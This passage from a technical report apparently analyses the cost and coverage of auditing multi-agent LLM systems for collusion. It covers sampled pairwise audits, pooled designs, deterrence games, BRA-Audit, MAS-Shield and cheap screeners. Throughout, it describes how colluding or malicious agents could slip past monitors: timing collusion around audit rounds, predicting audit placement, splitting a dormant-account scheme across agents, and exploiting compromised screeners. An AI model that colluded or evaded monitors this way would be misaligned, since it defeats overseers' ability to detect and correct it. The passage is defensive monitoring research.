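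How much this helps depends on how the audit's cost grows with the number of agents. If logs stay the same length, the same budget buys 13 times as many calls after a 13-fold fall in price. An audit with one call per agent can then cover 13 times as many agents, but a pairwise audit can cover only about √13, or 3.6, times as many. For each method, the table starts from a budget that just covers 100 agents.

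| Fall in price over one year | Agents covered, one call per agent | Agents covered, one call per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | 470 | 216 |
| 13-fold | 1,300 | 359 |
| 75-fold | 7,500 | 862 |

The estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls of 3.23-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5-fold on another, and a third estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. Under a pairwise audit, even a 1,000-fold fall would allow only about 32 times as many agents.

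Meanwhile, networks may grow. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures how much the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew. If a network grew at that rate while prices fell 13-fold, one call per agent would cost about a third as much as the year before. A pairwise audit would cost 63% more, because the number of pairs would grow about 21-fold (4.6²). The capacity is spread over many separate networks, so any one of them may grow more slowly, but it leaves room for very large ones. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models.

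Falling prices also make the agents cheaper to run, so the audit's share of total spending stays largely unchanged. If the auditor and the agents use the same model, a price cut lowers both costs by the same proportion, and a pairwise audit of 100 agents still reads 99 tokens for every token in the logs.

Stronger agents may need stronger auditors. The 13-fold figure is for a fixed level of performance, so an overseer who always buys the newest model does not get the full saving. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* also points out that reasoning models tend to do better the more one spends on running them, so the overseer has a reason to spend any savings on longer reasoning. The evidence that auditors must keep up with the best models is mixed. On TRAIL, Raj and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 scored 0.505 after searching further, compared with 0.498 for the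 higher-tier Fable 5, and cost about 64% as much. But those logs come from ordinary failures, and a cheaper auditor may do worse against a strong agent that is trying to hide something.

Lower prices also do not make it easier to find a passage in a long record. The joint record of 1,300 agents with 10,000-token logs is 13 million tokens long. Raj and colleagues found that accuracy fell as logs grew, both for the first answer and after further search. In the longest third of MegaRCA-Mix, where the median log is roughly 900,000 tokens, further search brought no improvement. *SAFARI* handles length better in one respect. It still reached a precision of 0.58 when the fault lay five times beyond the model's context window, though this means that about four in ten of the faults it named were wrong.

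## The case for checking a sample of pairs

An overseer without the resources to check every pair can check a random sample. The overseer doesn't need a theory about which agents might collude, and agents cannot learn a rule that predicts which pairs will be checked. The overseer can also control the amount of work by choosing how many pairs to draw. But most pairs go unchecked in any one round, and how much that matters depends mainly on how many agents are colluding together.

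### The chance of checking a guilty pair

Suppose the auditor checks each pair with probability q, independently of the others. A coalition of c agents contains c(c − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that the auditor checks at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(c(c − 1)/2)

In a network of 100 agents, q = 10% means about 495 calls a round instead of 4,950.

| Colluding agents | Pairs among them | Chance that one round checks at least one pair |
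|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 10 | 65% |
| 10 | 45 | 99% |

Sampling works well against large coalitions because the number of colluding pairs grows with the square of the coalition's size, just as the total number of pairs grows with the square of the network's size. If the coalition is a fixed share of the network, the number of checks needed therefore stays roughly constant. Checking about 250 random pairs gives a 90% chance of including at least one pair inside a ten-member coalition among 100 agents, and checking about 230 does the same for 120 colluders among 1,200.

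Two colluders are much harder to find. At q = 10%, it takes 22 independent rounds to reach a 90% chance of checking one particular pair. For 100 agents, that is about 10,900 calls, more than twice the 4,950 needed to check every pair once. The overseer could instead check the pairs in random order without repeats, which would cover them all in ten rounds. But then two agents who know they have already been checked can collude safely until the cycle ends.

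Sampling can keep the number of calls proportional to the number of agents, but the chance q of checking any given pair then falls as the network grows. At five calls per agent, q is about 10% for 100 agents and 0.8% for 1,200.

### What the formula assumes

The 22-round figure depends on the colluders leaving new evidence in every round. In the software team, the writer plants the dormant account once and the releaser activates it once. If the overseer doesn't draw that pair in that round, logs from later rounds may contain no evidence. An overseer who keeps old logs can continue to sample them and may still find the collusion, but too late to prevent the harm.

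The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises collusion whenever a guilty pair is checked. If the auditor recognises only 80% of guilty pairs, the effective value of q falls from 10% to 8%. The chance of catching five colluders then drops from 65% to 57%, and catching a particular pair with 90% probability takes 28 rounds. These figures still assume that each check is an independent chance to recognise collusion. More rounds won't help catch a kind of collusion that the auditor consistently fails to recognise.

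An auditor may need more than the right two records. When Xu gave language models two runs of the same request, one of which might show a leak, their balanced accuracy averaged 65.8%. Adding an explicit rule for comparing the runs raised it to 90.0%. With records of 16 turns and no rule, the models scored 55.9%, close to guessing. Xu's pairs were two runs of one assistant, but the same problem could arise with two agents' logs. The overseer should therefore tell the auditor what to compare.

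False alarms also accumulate. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, each round of 495 calls flags about 25 harmless pairs, so 22 rounds flag about 540. Reviewing these at 20 minutes each would take a person about 180 hours. After 22 rounds, there is a 90% chance that the auditor has checked the one harmful pair.

Finally, agents must not be able to predict which pairs will be checked. The overseer can ensure this by drawing pairs after the agents have acted and keeping the random seed out of their reach. An audit that pauses agents while they work is riskier, because two colluders may infer from the pause that they have been selected, and they can wait to collude until a round when they are not.

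### Reading several logs in one call

A call that reads 11 logs covers 55 pairs, compared with one pair for a call that reads two. *JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) uses such pooled calls to rank search results. Its groups come from experimental design theory, in which a balanced incomplete block design is a set of equal-sized groups where every pair of items appears together equally often. Checking pairs separately is the special case in which each group has two members.

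For 121 agents, a design called the affine plane of order 11 covers every pair exactly once. The overseer places the agents on an 11-by-11 grid and gives each a column number x and a row number y, both from 0 to 10. There are two kinds of pool:

- Each of the 11 columns is a pool.
- For each slope m and starting row b from 0 to 10, the agents with y = mx + b form a pool, where the arithmetic wraps round after 10. This gives 121 pools.

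Every pair of agents shares exactly one pool. Two agents in the same column share only that column's pool. Two agents in different columns share one sloping pool, because 11 is prime and only one slope connects them. The design has 132 pools of 11 agents, and each pool contains 55 pairs, which gives 132 × 55 = 7,260, the total number of pairs.

| 121 agents, 10,000 tokens per log | One call per pair | One call per pool |
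|---|---|---|
| Calls | 7,260 | 132 |
| Logs read, counting repeats | 14,520 | 1,452 |
| Tokens read | 145 million | 14.5 million |
| Tokens in each call | 20,000 | 110,000 |

The pooled audit makes 2% as many calls as an audit of every pair and reads a tenth as much text. It still reads each log 12 times, so a single pass would be far cheaper if one reading were enough.

Larger networks need larger pools to keep this advantage. For a prime p, the design handles p² agents in p² + p pools of p agents, so the number of calls grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Auditing 1,369 agents (37²) takes 1,406 calls instead of 936,396. But each call contains 37 logs, or 370,000 tokens, and the auditor reads each log 38 times. If the context window limits pools to a fixed size, the number of calls grows quadratically again. Dedov notes that balanced designs don't exist for every combination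 of sizes, but an overseer with 100 agents can use the 121-place grid and leave 21 places empty.

An overseer can also sample pools. Choosing 13 of the 132 at random gives every pair a 9.8% chance of being checked and takes 13 calls, instead of the roughly 700 needed to sample pairs separately at the same rate. If the overseer also shuffles the agents' places on the grid, the chance of checking at least one pair among five colluders is about 60%. This is slightly lower than with separate pairs because three colluders sometimes land in the same pool. But such a pool can reveal harm that shows only when someone reads those three agents' logs together. The full set of pools covers 7.6% of all groups of three, while pair calls cover none.

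When the auditor flags a pool without naming the agents involved, the overseer may have to check all 55 pairs in it. If the auditor wrongly flags 5% of pools, that adds about 360 calls, for a total of around 500. A pool offers more chances for a false alarm than a pair does, so the rate may well be higher. At 30%, the total would be about 2,300 calls, under a third of the 7,260 needed to check every pair.

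### What an auditor loses by reading more at once

The saving is worthwhile only if the auditor still notices what it would have noticed by examining each pair separately. Research on ranking and grading gives mixed evidence on this. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) compares pairwise judging with ranking in a single call, using 15 formulations of engineering problems. Judging all 105 pairs separately cost $0.47 and took 42 minutes. Ranking all 15 in one call cost $0.02 and took under two minutes, and the result agreed with the reference ranking about as well (a correlation of 0.86, against 0.85 for the pairs). The 15 formulations fitted easily in one prompt.

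Much larger pools produce worse rankings. Dedov had GPT-4.1 mini look for the most relevant of 1,000 shuffled passages. A single call with all 1,000 scored 57.7 on a measure of how well the top ten were chosen, on which a perfect ranker would have scored 96.4. Thirty overlapping pools of 100 passages scored 70.9, although at most 30% of the pairs can have appeared together in a pool. The pools used three times as many tokens but took 8 seconds instead of 21, because the calls ran at the same time.

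How the overseer fills the pools may also matter. *Deal With It* (Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues, 2026) studies rankers that split documents into groups and keep a fixed number from each, so a group with too many good documents loses some. Dealing the documents into groups in turn from a rough initial ranking cut the share of searches that needed repair calls from 59% to 14%. An auditor that names only the two most suspicious logs in each pool could miss others in the same way. With the 11-by-11 grid, the overseer can place up to 12 suspicious agents so that no pool contains more than two of them, and every pair of agents still shares a pool once.

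Asking a model for several judgments in one call can also make each judgment less accurate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging several criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of the two judges became more likely to mark a criterion as met. In an audit, this bias could cause false alarms or missed cases, depending on how the overseer words the question.

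The size of the loss seems to depend on the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that judges' scores changed by between −6.5 and +2.3 points when they checked research reports against two to four criteria per call instead of one. For agents' coding work, the judges' scores fell by as much as 35 points with five criteria per call. Coding logs are closer to what an auditor of agents reads, which is a reason for caution. But these tests asked the judge several questions about one piece of work, whereas in a pooled audit the judge can answer one question about several logs.

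Record length affects some models much more than others. Xu gave seven models both runs and the rule for comparing them, and lengthened the records from 2 to 64 turns. Only two models got worse, but they lost up to 39 points. An overseer should therefore test its chosen auditor on pools of the intended size, using logs with planted collusion.

Pools can be worth using even if such a test shows that they are less accurate than separate checks of pairs. Checking all 132 pools takes 14.5 million tokens, enough to check only a tenth of the pairs separately. If the auditor recognises 80% of the guilty pairs it checks, checking that tenth gives an 8% chance of catching two particular colluders. The pools do better as long as the auditor recognises more than 8% of the guilty pairs inside them. For an overseer who must catch nearly every case and can pay for all 7,260 calls, even a modest loss of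 accuracy from pooling may be too much.

### Estimating the pairs nobody checked

If the scores of different pairs follow a pattern, an overseer can check some pairs and estimate the rest. Suppose each agent has a number, and a pair's score is the sum of its two agents' numbers. Agents A and B score 0.6 together, A and C score 0.5, and B and C score 0.3. A's number must then be 0.4, B's 0.2 and C's 0.1. If A and a fourth agent, D, score 0.7, D's number is 0.3, so B and D should score 0.5 and C and D should score 0.4. Four checks are therefore enough to find the scores of all six pairs. With 100 agents there are only 100 numbers to find, so a few hundred well-chosen checks could in principle be enough for all 4,950 pairs.

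The most developed work on this uses a score from Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*. Their judge doesn't rate quality. It reads two responses and decides whether they come from the same source, such as two summaries of one article. The score, called TVD-MI (total variation distance mutual information), is:

TVD-MI estimate = TPR + TNR − 1

TPR is the share of same-source pairs that the judge labels correctly, and TNR is the same share for different-source pairs. If these are 90% and 70%, the score is 0.6. A judge that guesses scores 0 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. The score is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so by Xu's bound it can't exceed the total variation distance between same-source and different-source pairs.

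Robertson and Koyejo chose this question because it is harder to game than a question about quality. Distorting an answer without adding anything from the source cannot increase the information it shares with other agents' answers. They tested the idea on translation, summarisation and peer review with about 30 agents per task, some faithful and others instructed to distort their answers or make little effort. They measured how often a pair of faithful agents scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic agent. TVD-MI ranked the pairs correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 66% for a judge of quality that also saw the source. On peer reviews, TVD-MI's accuracy was only 54%.

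Adding misleading surface patterns to one set of summaries lowered the figure from 77% to between 71% and 76%, while the quality judge's fell as low as 54%. But comparing all the agents took 870 calls per text, or 4.35 million in total.

Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, reduces this cost with an item-response model, a method that psychologists use to separate people's ability from the difficulty of test questions. The model is:

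s_ij ≈ θ_i − b_j

Here s_ij is agent i's average TVD-MI score on text j across its comparisons with all the other agents, θ_i measures how informative the agent's answers are, and b_j is the text's difficulty. For 30 agents and 200 medical texts, Robertson fitted the model to 33% of the agent-text scores and predicted scores that the fit had not used. The root-mean-square error was 0.117, compared with 0.111 when the model was fitted to 80% of the scores. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.31. The agents' ranking also barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.972. Results were similar for translation and peer review.

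Filling in only a third of Robertson's table still takes a number of calls that grows with the square of the number of agents, because each entry is an average over comparisons with every other agent. Robertson also found it hard to keep the sampled entries sufficiently connected when they covered less than 15% of the table.

Collusion poses a deeper problem, as the four-agent example shows. If C and D secretly share information and would score 0.9 together, the estimate would still be 0.4, because nobody checked that pair. Their average scores would not reveal it either. In a network of 100 agents, raising one pair's score by 0.5 changes the average of each agent in the pair by only 0.005, far less than Robertson's error of 0.117. The method can identify an agent that does badly compared with everyone else, but it is poorly suited to finding two agents that behave unusually only with each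 other.

A high score isn't evidence of collusion. The two writers in the software team would share a lot of information because they work from the same brief, including its mistake about the currency. Robertson and Koyejo warn that their score measures information shared with peers, not correctness, and that they did not test agents that deliberately maximise their overlap.

A later paper, *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026), proposes running one agent repeatedly on the same task and on new ones, and counting how many runs it takes to get an answer that matches the first. These counts give an unbiased estimate of how much the agent's answers reveal about its task. The method needs no comparisons between agents, but the number of runs is random and has no upper limit. If an answer matches 2% of those on new tasks, the search takes 50 runs on average, which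 would be expensive for agents that work for hours. The work is theoretical, and a score based on one agent's answers cannot show what two agents do together.

### Audits as a deterrent

A random audit that rarely catches anyone can still discourage collusion if agents respond to the expected penalty. Suppose two agents gain g from colluding and face a penalty F if the auditor catches them. If the auditor checks the pair with probability q and detects collusion in a checked pair with probability d, colluding is no longer worthwhile once q × d × F is greater than g. At q = 10% and d = 80%, the penalty must be more than 12.5 times the gain.

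*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a game of this kind for fraud in areas such as social services and credit. The auditor commits to a policy first, and the agents then play the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. The paper gives efficient algorithms for finding the best policy, including when the audit budget is limited. Because the auditor commits first, it can announce the audit probabilities, as long as it keeps the draw secret.

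Agents that learn by trial and error may not respond as this calculation suggests. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies a team that earns a shared reward for completed tasks. Several agents witness each task, and any of them can stop it by reporting it. An auditor checks agents individually rather than in pairs. It checks agent i with probability a_i and fines it F_i if it stayed silent about an unsafe task. The expected penalty for silence is then c_i + F_i × a_i, where c_i is a small penalty that applies even without audits.

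If all agents share one policy but act independently, and each stays silent with probability p, the team's expected reward is:

J(p) = Bp^k − Dp

B is the total benefit of the unsafe tasks, k is the number of witnesses per task, and D is the total expected penalty for silence. With B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4, universal silence earns −0.5 and universal reporting earns 0. But if a silent team starts reporting 10% of the time, its reward falls from −0.5 to −0.69, because a few reports stop many tasks while most agents are still penalized for silence. A learner that improves in small steps therefore goes back to silence. Preventing this requires D to be at least kB, which is 4 here, although any D above 1 makes universal reporting better than universal silence.

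Casheekar and Tangirala avoid much of this cost by giving the witnesses of each task separate policies and concentrating audits on one group at a time. Once the first group learns to report, its reports stop many of the tasks that rewarded the other groups' silence, so the others need less deterrence. Their reference allocation follows this principle and leaves 40 to 51 of the 64 agents in each game unaudited. They compare it with two alternatives:

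- Uniform audits check every agent with the same probability, much like drawing every pair with the same probability.
- Coalition audits look at every possible group of silent agents, compare the group's expected cost with the benefit of the tasks it completes, and make the lowest of these ratios as high as possible.

The experiments trained small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent, using budgets from 0.5 to 8 times that of the reference allocation, capped at the budget needed to audit every agent. The table shows the average share of unsafe tasks that the agents still completed. The number in brackets is how many of 48 runs ended with the agents completing under 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones.

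| Budget | Reference audits | Uniform audits | Coalition audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% (0) | 99.99% (0) | 99.34% (0) |
| 1 | 51.20% (9) | 99.95% (0) | 88.20% (1) |
| 2 | 37.84% (18) | 99.77% (0) | 45.05% (11) |
| 4 | 25.33% (29) | 52.87% (21) | 4.17% (37) |
| 8 | 1.86% (44) | 9.30% (41) | 0.03% (48) |

Uniform audits had almost no effect until the budget reached four times the reference level. Coalition audits did better than uniform ones at every budget, and better than the reference allocation at the two highest.

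A second experiment used 24 new games in which every allocation had the same budget and imposed the same total deterrence. At the reference level, agents completed 57% of unsafe tasks under reference audits and nearly 100% under both uniform and coalition audits. Even the reference allocation succeeded fully in only 22 of 192 runs. Where the auditor checks can therefore matter as much as how often, which is a reason to avoid purely uniform sampling when the aim is to change what agents learn.

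Coordination among the agents also affects recovery. At the reference budget, a single policy shared by all agents never recovered when they acted independently, but it recovered in all 48 runs when one random draw decided for all of them whether to report.

These results are hard to apply to language-model agents. The networks were tiny, each game lasted one step, and the auditor knew which situations were unsafe and could verify whether an agent had stayed silent. Fines affected the agents directly through training, but an agent that is no longer being trained may not respond to a penalty at all. The allocation also depends on knowing who witnesses each task. When 10% of tasks in the designers' records had the wrong witnesses, the share of unsafe tasks completed under the reference approach rose from 51% to 66%.

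## The case for auditing only where the risk is greatest

Random sampling gives every pair of agents the same chance of being checked, however much influence the pair has on the network. But an overseer often knows which outputs feed many others and which actions can do far more damage than most. BRA-Audit and MAS-Shield use the shape of the network to decide where to look, and the gated audit of Zhang, Yang and Xu uses rules about actions. These designs audit outputs, agents or actions instead of pairs, so the number of calls grows roughly in proportion to the amount of work. Their coverage is incomplete because any selection rule skips something, and a fixed rule skips the same things each time.

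### Placing audits on the communication graph

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, draw a communication graph in which each point is an output, such as a message or a tool result, and an arrow runs to every later output that depends on it. Before each round of work, the system places audits at a fixed share of the points. It bases the choice on these quantities:

- An output's audit gap is the number of rounds since an auditor last inspected the agent that produced it. The gap is 1 if that happened in the previous round.
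- Its downstream reach is the number of outputs that depend on it, directly or through others, plus the output itself.
- Its exposure is the audit gap multiplied by the downstream reach.

An error can travel along the arrows, so each output also inherits exposure from earlier ones. The cumulative exposure of an output v is:

C(v) = Σ audit gap(u) × reach(u)

The sum covers v itself and every earlier output u that leads to v along some path with no audit on it. BRA-Audit is designed to minimise the total of C(v) over all outputs. There are about 10²⁸ ways to choose 40 outputs out of 100, which is too many to try, so the system works greedily. It places the audit that lowers the total most, recalculates, and repeats until the budget runs out. This takes only arithmetic and no model calls.

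Suppose each output in the software team with one writer depends only on the one before. If an auditor inspected all four agents in the previous round, every audit gap is 1 and exposure equals reach.

| Output | Exposure | Cumulative exposure, no audits | Fall in the total if audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's brief | 4 | 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Writer's code | 3 | 7 | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| Reviewer's approval | 2 | 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
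| Releaser's release | 1 | 10 | 10 × 0 = 0 |

Auditing the code stops the 7 points built up by then from passing to the approval and the release. This reduces the total by 14, from 30 to 16, the largest reduction available from a single audit, so the code gets the first audit. Auditing the brief second would reduce the total by another 4, compared with 2 for the approval and none for the release, so the brief comes next.

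The auditor reads back from its audit point along each branch until it reaches an earlier audit point. If the only audit is at the code, the auditor also reads the brief. If it finds nothing wrong, later audits in that round treat the code as trusted. Otherwise the system performs a rollback, in which it blocks the code, discards the work the auditor read, has the agents redo it, and audits it again before anything downstream goes ahead. If the auditor noticed that the brief had the price list in the wrong currency, the agents would redo the brief and the code, but the reviewer and the releaser would not yet have wasted any work.

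The second audit in this example shows a weakness of this approach, because it goes to the brief, which the auditor at the code would have read anyway, while nobody reads the approval or the release. An audit at the release would have covered all four outputs with the same two calls. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, argues more generally that a defence cannot reliably detect a failure if it does not observe the relevant interaction.

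BRA-Audit partly addresses this in two ways. First, a skipped agent's audit gap keeps growing. If the reviewer's gap reaches 5 while the others stay at 1, the exposure of the approval rises from 2 to 10. Auditing the approval then lowers the total by 17, compared with 14 for the code, so the system audits the approval first. Second, in the final round, the system must audit the agent that produces the final result. Without that requirement, it would never audit an output with nothing downstream, however long the output's agent had gone unchecked. With two audits in the final round, the system would check the release and the code, which together cover the whole chain.

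These answers work better against errors that spread than against collusion. Suppose the auditor checking the code accepts the dormant administrator account as a testing aid. The auditor checking the release then trusts the code and sees an ordinary change of settings. A single audit at the release, with no earlier audit point, would have put both halves of the scheme into one call. The placement of audits also depends only on the graph and the audit history, so an agent with access to both could predict when an auditor would read its output.

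### What BRA-Audit recovers, and at what cost

The main test uses AgentsNet (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which each agent can exchange messages only with its neighbours. The BRA-Audit tests use networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. The agents must agree on a value, elect one leader, form pairs, choose groups that differ from their neighbours' groups, or pick a minimal set of coordinators so that every connection has a coordinator on at least one end.

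Grötschla and colleagues point out that the coordinator task is a way to decide where to audit. In the five-agent software team, only the planner and the reviewer need to be coordinators, because one of them sends or receives every message. An auditor could read every message from their two logs, but would still miss the collusion over the dormant account, which involves no messages between the writer and the releaser. If every agent in a network wrote to every other, all but one would have to be coordinators.

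Wang and colleagues made 20% of the agents malicious and instructed them to inject false claims and corrupted results so that the task would fail. The table shows average scores over the five tasks. The token counts include the agents' own work.

| Set-up | Score | Tokens | Extra tokens compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious agents | 0.82 | 26,700 | – |
| Malicious agents, no defence | 0.44 | 39,500 | – |
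| GuardAgent | 0.57 | 42,800 | 3,300 |
| AuditAgent | 0.71 | 48,400 | 8,900 |
| TrinityGuard | 0.76 | 55,000 | 15,500 |
| BRA-Audit | 0.82 | 54,500 | 15,000 |
| PeerGuard | 0.84 | 65,800 | 26,300 |
| Multi-agent debate | 0.87 | 76,100 | 36,600 |

GuardAgent turns safety requirements into executable checks. AuditAgent adapts the method of *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* to check each round. TrinityGuard assigns its monitors to fixed places in advance. In PeerGuard, agents inspect one another, and in a debate they discuss their answers over several rounds.

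BRA-Audit restored the score to what it was without malicious agents. It used 17% fewer tokens in total than PeerGuard, but much of each total comes from the agents' own work. Excluding that work, BRA-Audit used 43% fewer.

PeerGuard and debate scored higher than the network did without any malicious agents, so some of their benefit must come from helping the agents do the task, and the scores are not detection rates. Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The attack cut the score for agreeing on a value from 0.96 to 0.07, and BRA-Audit fully restored it. On leader election, BRA-Audit reached 0.52, compared with 0.59 without an attack.

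Wang and colleagues also varied the share of outputs audited, testing on 150 reasoning questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark and on a task in which agents develop research ideas together.

| Share audited | Reasoning: score | Audit tokens | Rollback tokens | Research: score | Audit tokens | Rollback tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.760 | 740 | 2,840 | 0.757 | 2,240 | 13,140 |
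| 40%, random places | 0.820 | 2,140 | 1,760 | 0.821 | 5,430 | 9,130 |
| 40%, BRA-Audit's places | 0.860 | 2,090 | 1,810 | 0.902 | 5,820 | 9,380 |
| 60% | 0.873 | 3,910 | 1,350 | 0.906 | 9,110 | 7,170 |
| 100% | 0.893 | 5,570 | 940 | 0.897 | 11,130 | 5,640 |

At the same budget, BRA-Audit's placement beat random placement on both tasks, though on the reasoning questions the difference was only about six answers in 150. Auditing a random 40% of the outputs beat auditing the 20% that BRA-Audit chose, so good placement did not make up for halving the budget. More audits reduced the cost of rollback, because they caught errors before much work depended on them, but total cost still rose.

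False alarms also increased with the budget. On runs with no malicious agents, BRA-Audit raised none at a 20% budget. At 40%, it raised them in 4.7% of the reasoning runs and 6% of the research runs. At 100%, those rates rose to 12% and 16%. A false alarm can cause sound work to be redone.

The audit gap contributed more than an agent's downstream reach in the graph. Removing the audit gap lowered the AgentsNet score from 0.82 to 0.76, while removing downstream reach lowered it to 0.79. An overseer who cannot draw the graph could therefore get part of the benefit by giving priority to agents that have gone longest without an audit.

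Networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents used totals of 18,900, 41,900 and 102,800 tokens respectively, roughly twice what they used with neither malicious agents nor audits. The ratio did not rise with network size, which is encouraging given the concern about quadratic growth, but 16 agents is a small network. The malicious agents were instructed to spread bad information, so the results are evidence about cascading errors but provide little evidence about agents that hide a joint plan.

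### Central agents, small screeners and a panel

BRA-Audit pays for a full auditor at every point it selects. *MAS-Shield*, by several of the same researchers, puts cheaper models in front of the expensive ones:

1. It scores each agent by adding three measures: how many others the agent is connected to, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else. It selects the top 30%.
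2. For each selected agent's output, it draws three small models at random from a pool of auditors. Each answers only "pass" or "escalate". The output goes through if all three pass it.
3. If any of the three escalates, a panel of large models examines the output and decides by majority vote.

If the panel finds an error, the system traces it back through the agents that supplied the faulty output. If a selected agent's output looks sound, the system treats the agents behind it as reliable and skips them.

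*MAS-Shield* gives the expected cost of the last two steps as the cost of the screeners plus the escalation rate times the cost of the panel. Including the selection step, the cost for n agents is:

Cost = τ · n · (m · c_s + η · N · c_a)

Here τ is the share of agents selected, m is the number of screeners per output, η is the share of screened outputs that go to the panel, and N is the number of auditors on the panel. Each screener call costs c_s, and each auditor call costs c_a.

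Suppose there are 100 agents with one output each, and a call costs 1 unit for a screener and 20 for a large auditor. If three screeners check each selected output and escalate 12% of them to a panel of six large auditors, the average cost per selected output is 3 + 0.12 × 120 = 17.4 units. The panel accounts for more than 80% of this, even at such a low escalation rate. Auditing the 30 selected outputs would cost 522 units, compared with 2,000 for one large-auditor call per agent and 99,000 for one per pair. The 12% rate is realistic, since the screeners in the paper's tests wrongly escalated between 10.9% and 12.7% of harmless outputs. The panel then reduced the false-alarm rate to between 1.9% and 3.1%.

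The main experiments had six workers, one of them malicious, and six auditors. Selecting 30% of the workers means auditing about two. On average across four sets of questions and five network shapes, the attacks lowered accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, and MAS-Shield restored 19.8 of those points. The paper's 92.5% recovery rate is the share of lost accuracy regained, not the share of attacks caught.

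MAS-Shield added 13.9% to the running time when there was no attack, compared with 48% for a majority vote on every output, so the extra delay was 71% smaller. Under attack, MAS-Shield added 25.6% and the majority vote added 46.7%, so the extra delay was only 45% smaller, presumably because more outputs went to the panel.

Auditing central agents helped most in chains, stars and trees, where accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher than with randomly chosen agents and within a point of auditing everyone. In rings and fully connected networks, it was at most 0.3 points better than random selection, because every agent is equally central. In a fully connected network, every pair also exchanges messages, so an overseer cannot save calls by checking only the pairs that do. Selecting central agents therefore helps least where there are the most pairs to check.

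Selecting agents by position also leaves a gap. The reviewer is the most central member of the software team on all three measures, so if MAS-Shield audits only one agent, it audits the reviewer, whose approval looks sound. It skips the writer who planted the dormant account and the releaser, who acts later. *MAS-Shield* argues that most errors have to pass through a central agent to do damage. That is reasonable for misinformation, but a releaser with access to the live website can do harm from the edge of the network.

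### When the screeners are compromised

*MAS-Shield* also considers attackers who control some of the auditors. In a design with only one auditor, an attacker who controlled it reduced accuracy in a chain of agents to 52%, below the 68% the attacked network reached with no defence. MAS-Shield kept accuracy at 91%.

A bad output can get past the screeners if all of them are compromised. If f of the n auditors are compromised and the system draws m at random, the chance of that is:

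P = C(f, m) / C(n, m) ≈ (f/n)^m

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m auditors out of n. *MAS-Shield* assumes that the attacker controls fewer than a third of the auditors, which means at most one of the six in its main experiments. The exact chance that all three screeners are compromised is therefore zero, although the approximation gives 0.5%. A pool of 30 auditors with nine compromised is a better test. For any one output, the chance that every screener is compromised is then 84/4,060, or 2.1%, with three screeners and 0.5% with four. An agent that produces 100 bad outputs has an 88% chance of getting at least one past three screeners in this way, and a 37% chance with four.

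A compromised auditor can also force unnecessary panel reviews by always voting to escalate. With one such auditor among six, half of all draws of three include it, so at least half of the screened outputs go to the panel. In the 100-agent example, that raises the cost from 522 units to at least 1,890, nearly as much as calling the large auditor once for every agent.

The formula also leaves out the chance that honest screeners make the same mistake. Three copies of one small model are likely to miss the same attack, and drawing them at random doesn't help. *MAS-Shield* acknowledges that elaborate attacks may exploit weaknesses that small models share and get past all of them, and suggests substituting screeners trained for the domain. In its tests on mathematics questions in a chain of agents, accuracy under attack rose from 74% with a 4-billion-parameter screener to 81% with a 14-billion-parameter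 one.

### What a cheap first screen saves

The same calculation applies whenever a cheap screen decides which cases an expensive auditor sees. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-LiteMAS*, write it in terms of the screen's accuracy:

ρ = π · r + (1 − π) · f

Cost per case = C_screen + ρ · C_auditor

Share of all cases that are harmful and missed by the screen = π · (1 − r)

π is the share of cases that are harmful, r is the screen's detection rate and f is its false-alarm rate, which together give ρ, the share that goes on to the auditor. The screen saves money as long as C_screen is less than (1 − ρ) · C_auditor.

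Suppose we have the 1,000 logs from the first section, 20 of them harmful, and count each screening as a twentieth of an audit call. The table gives the total in audit calls, compared with 1,000 for auditing every log.

| Screen's detection rate | Screen's false-alarm rate | Logs sent to the auditor | Total cost | Harmful logs missed by the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 65 | 115 | 4 |
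| 80% | 30% | 310 | 360 | 4 |
| 40% | 5% | 57 | 107 | 12 |

When harm is rare, the cost of auditing depends almost entirely on the screen's false-alarm rate. A screen that misses more harm is slightly cheaper, so an overseer who watches only spending will not notice that the screen is bad. The auditor cannot catch what the screen misses, because it never sees those logs. If the screen catches 80% of harmful logs and the auditor recognises 90% of those it sees, the whole system catches only 72%.

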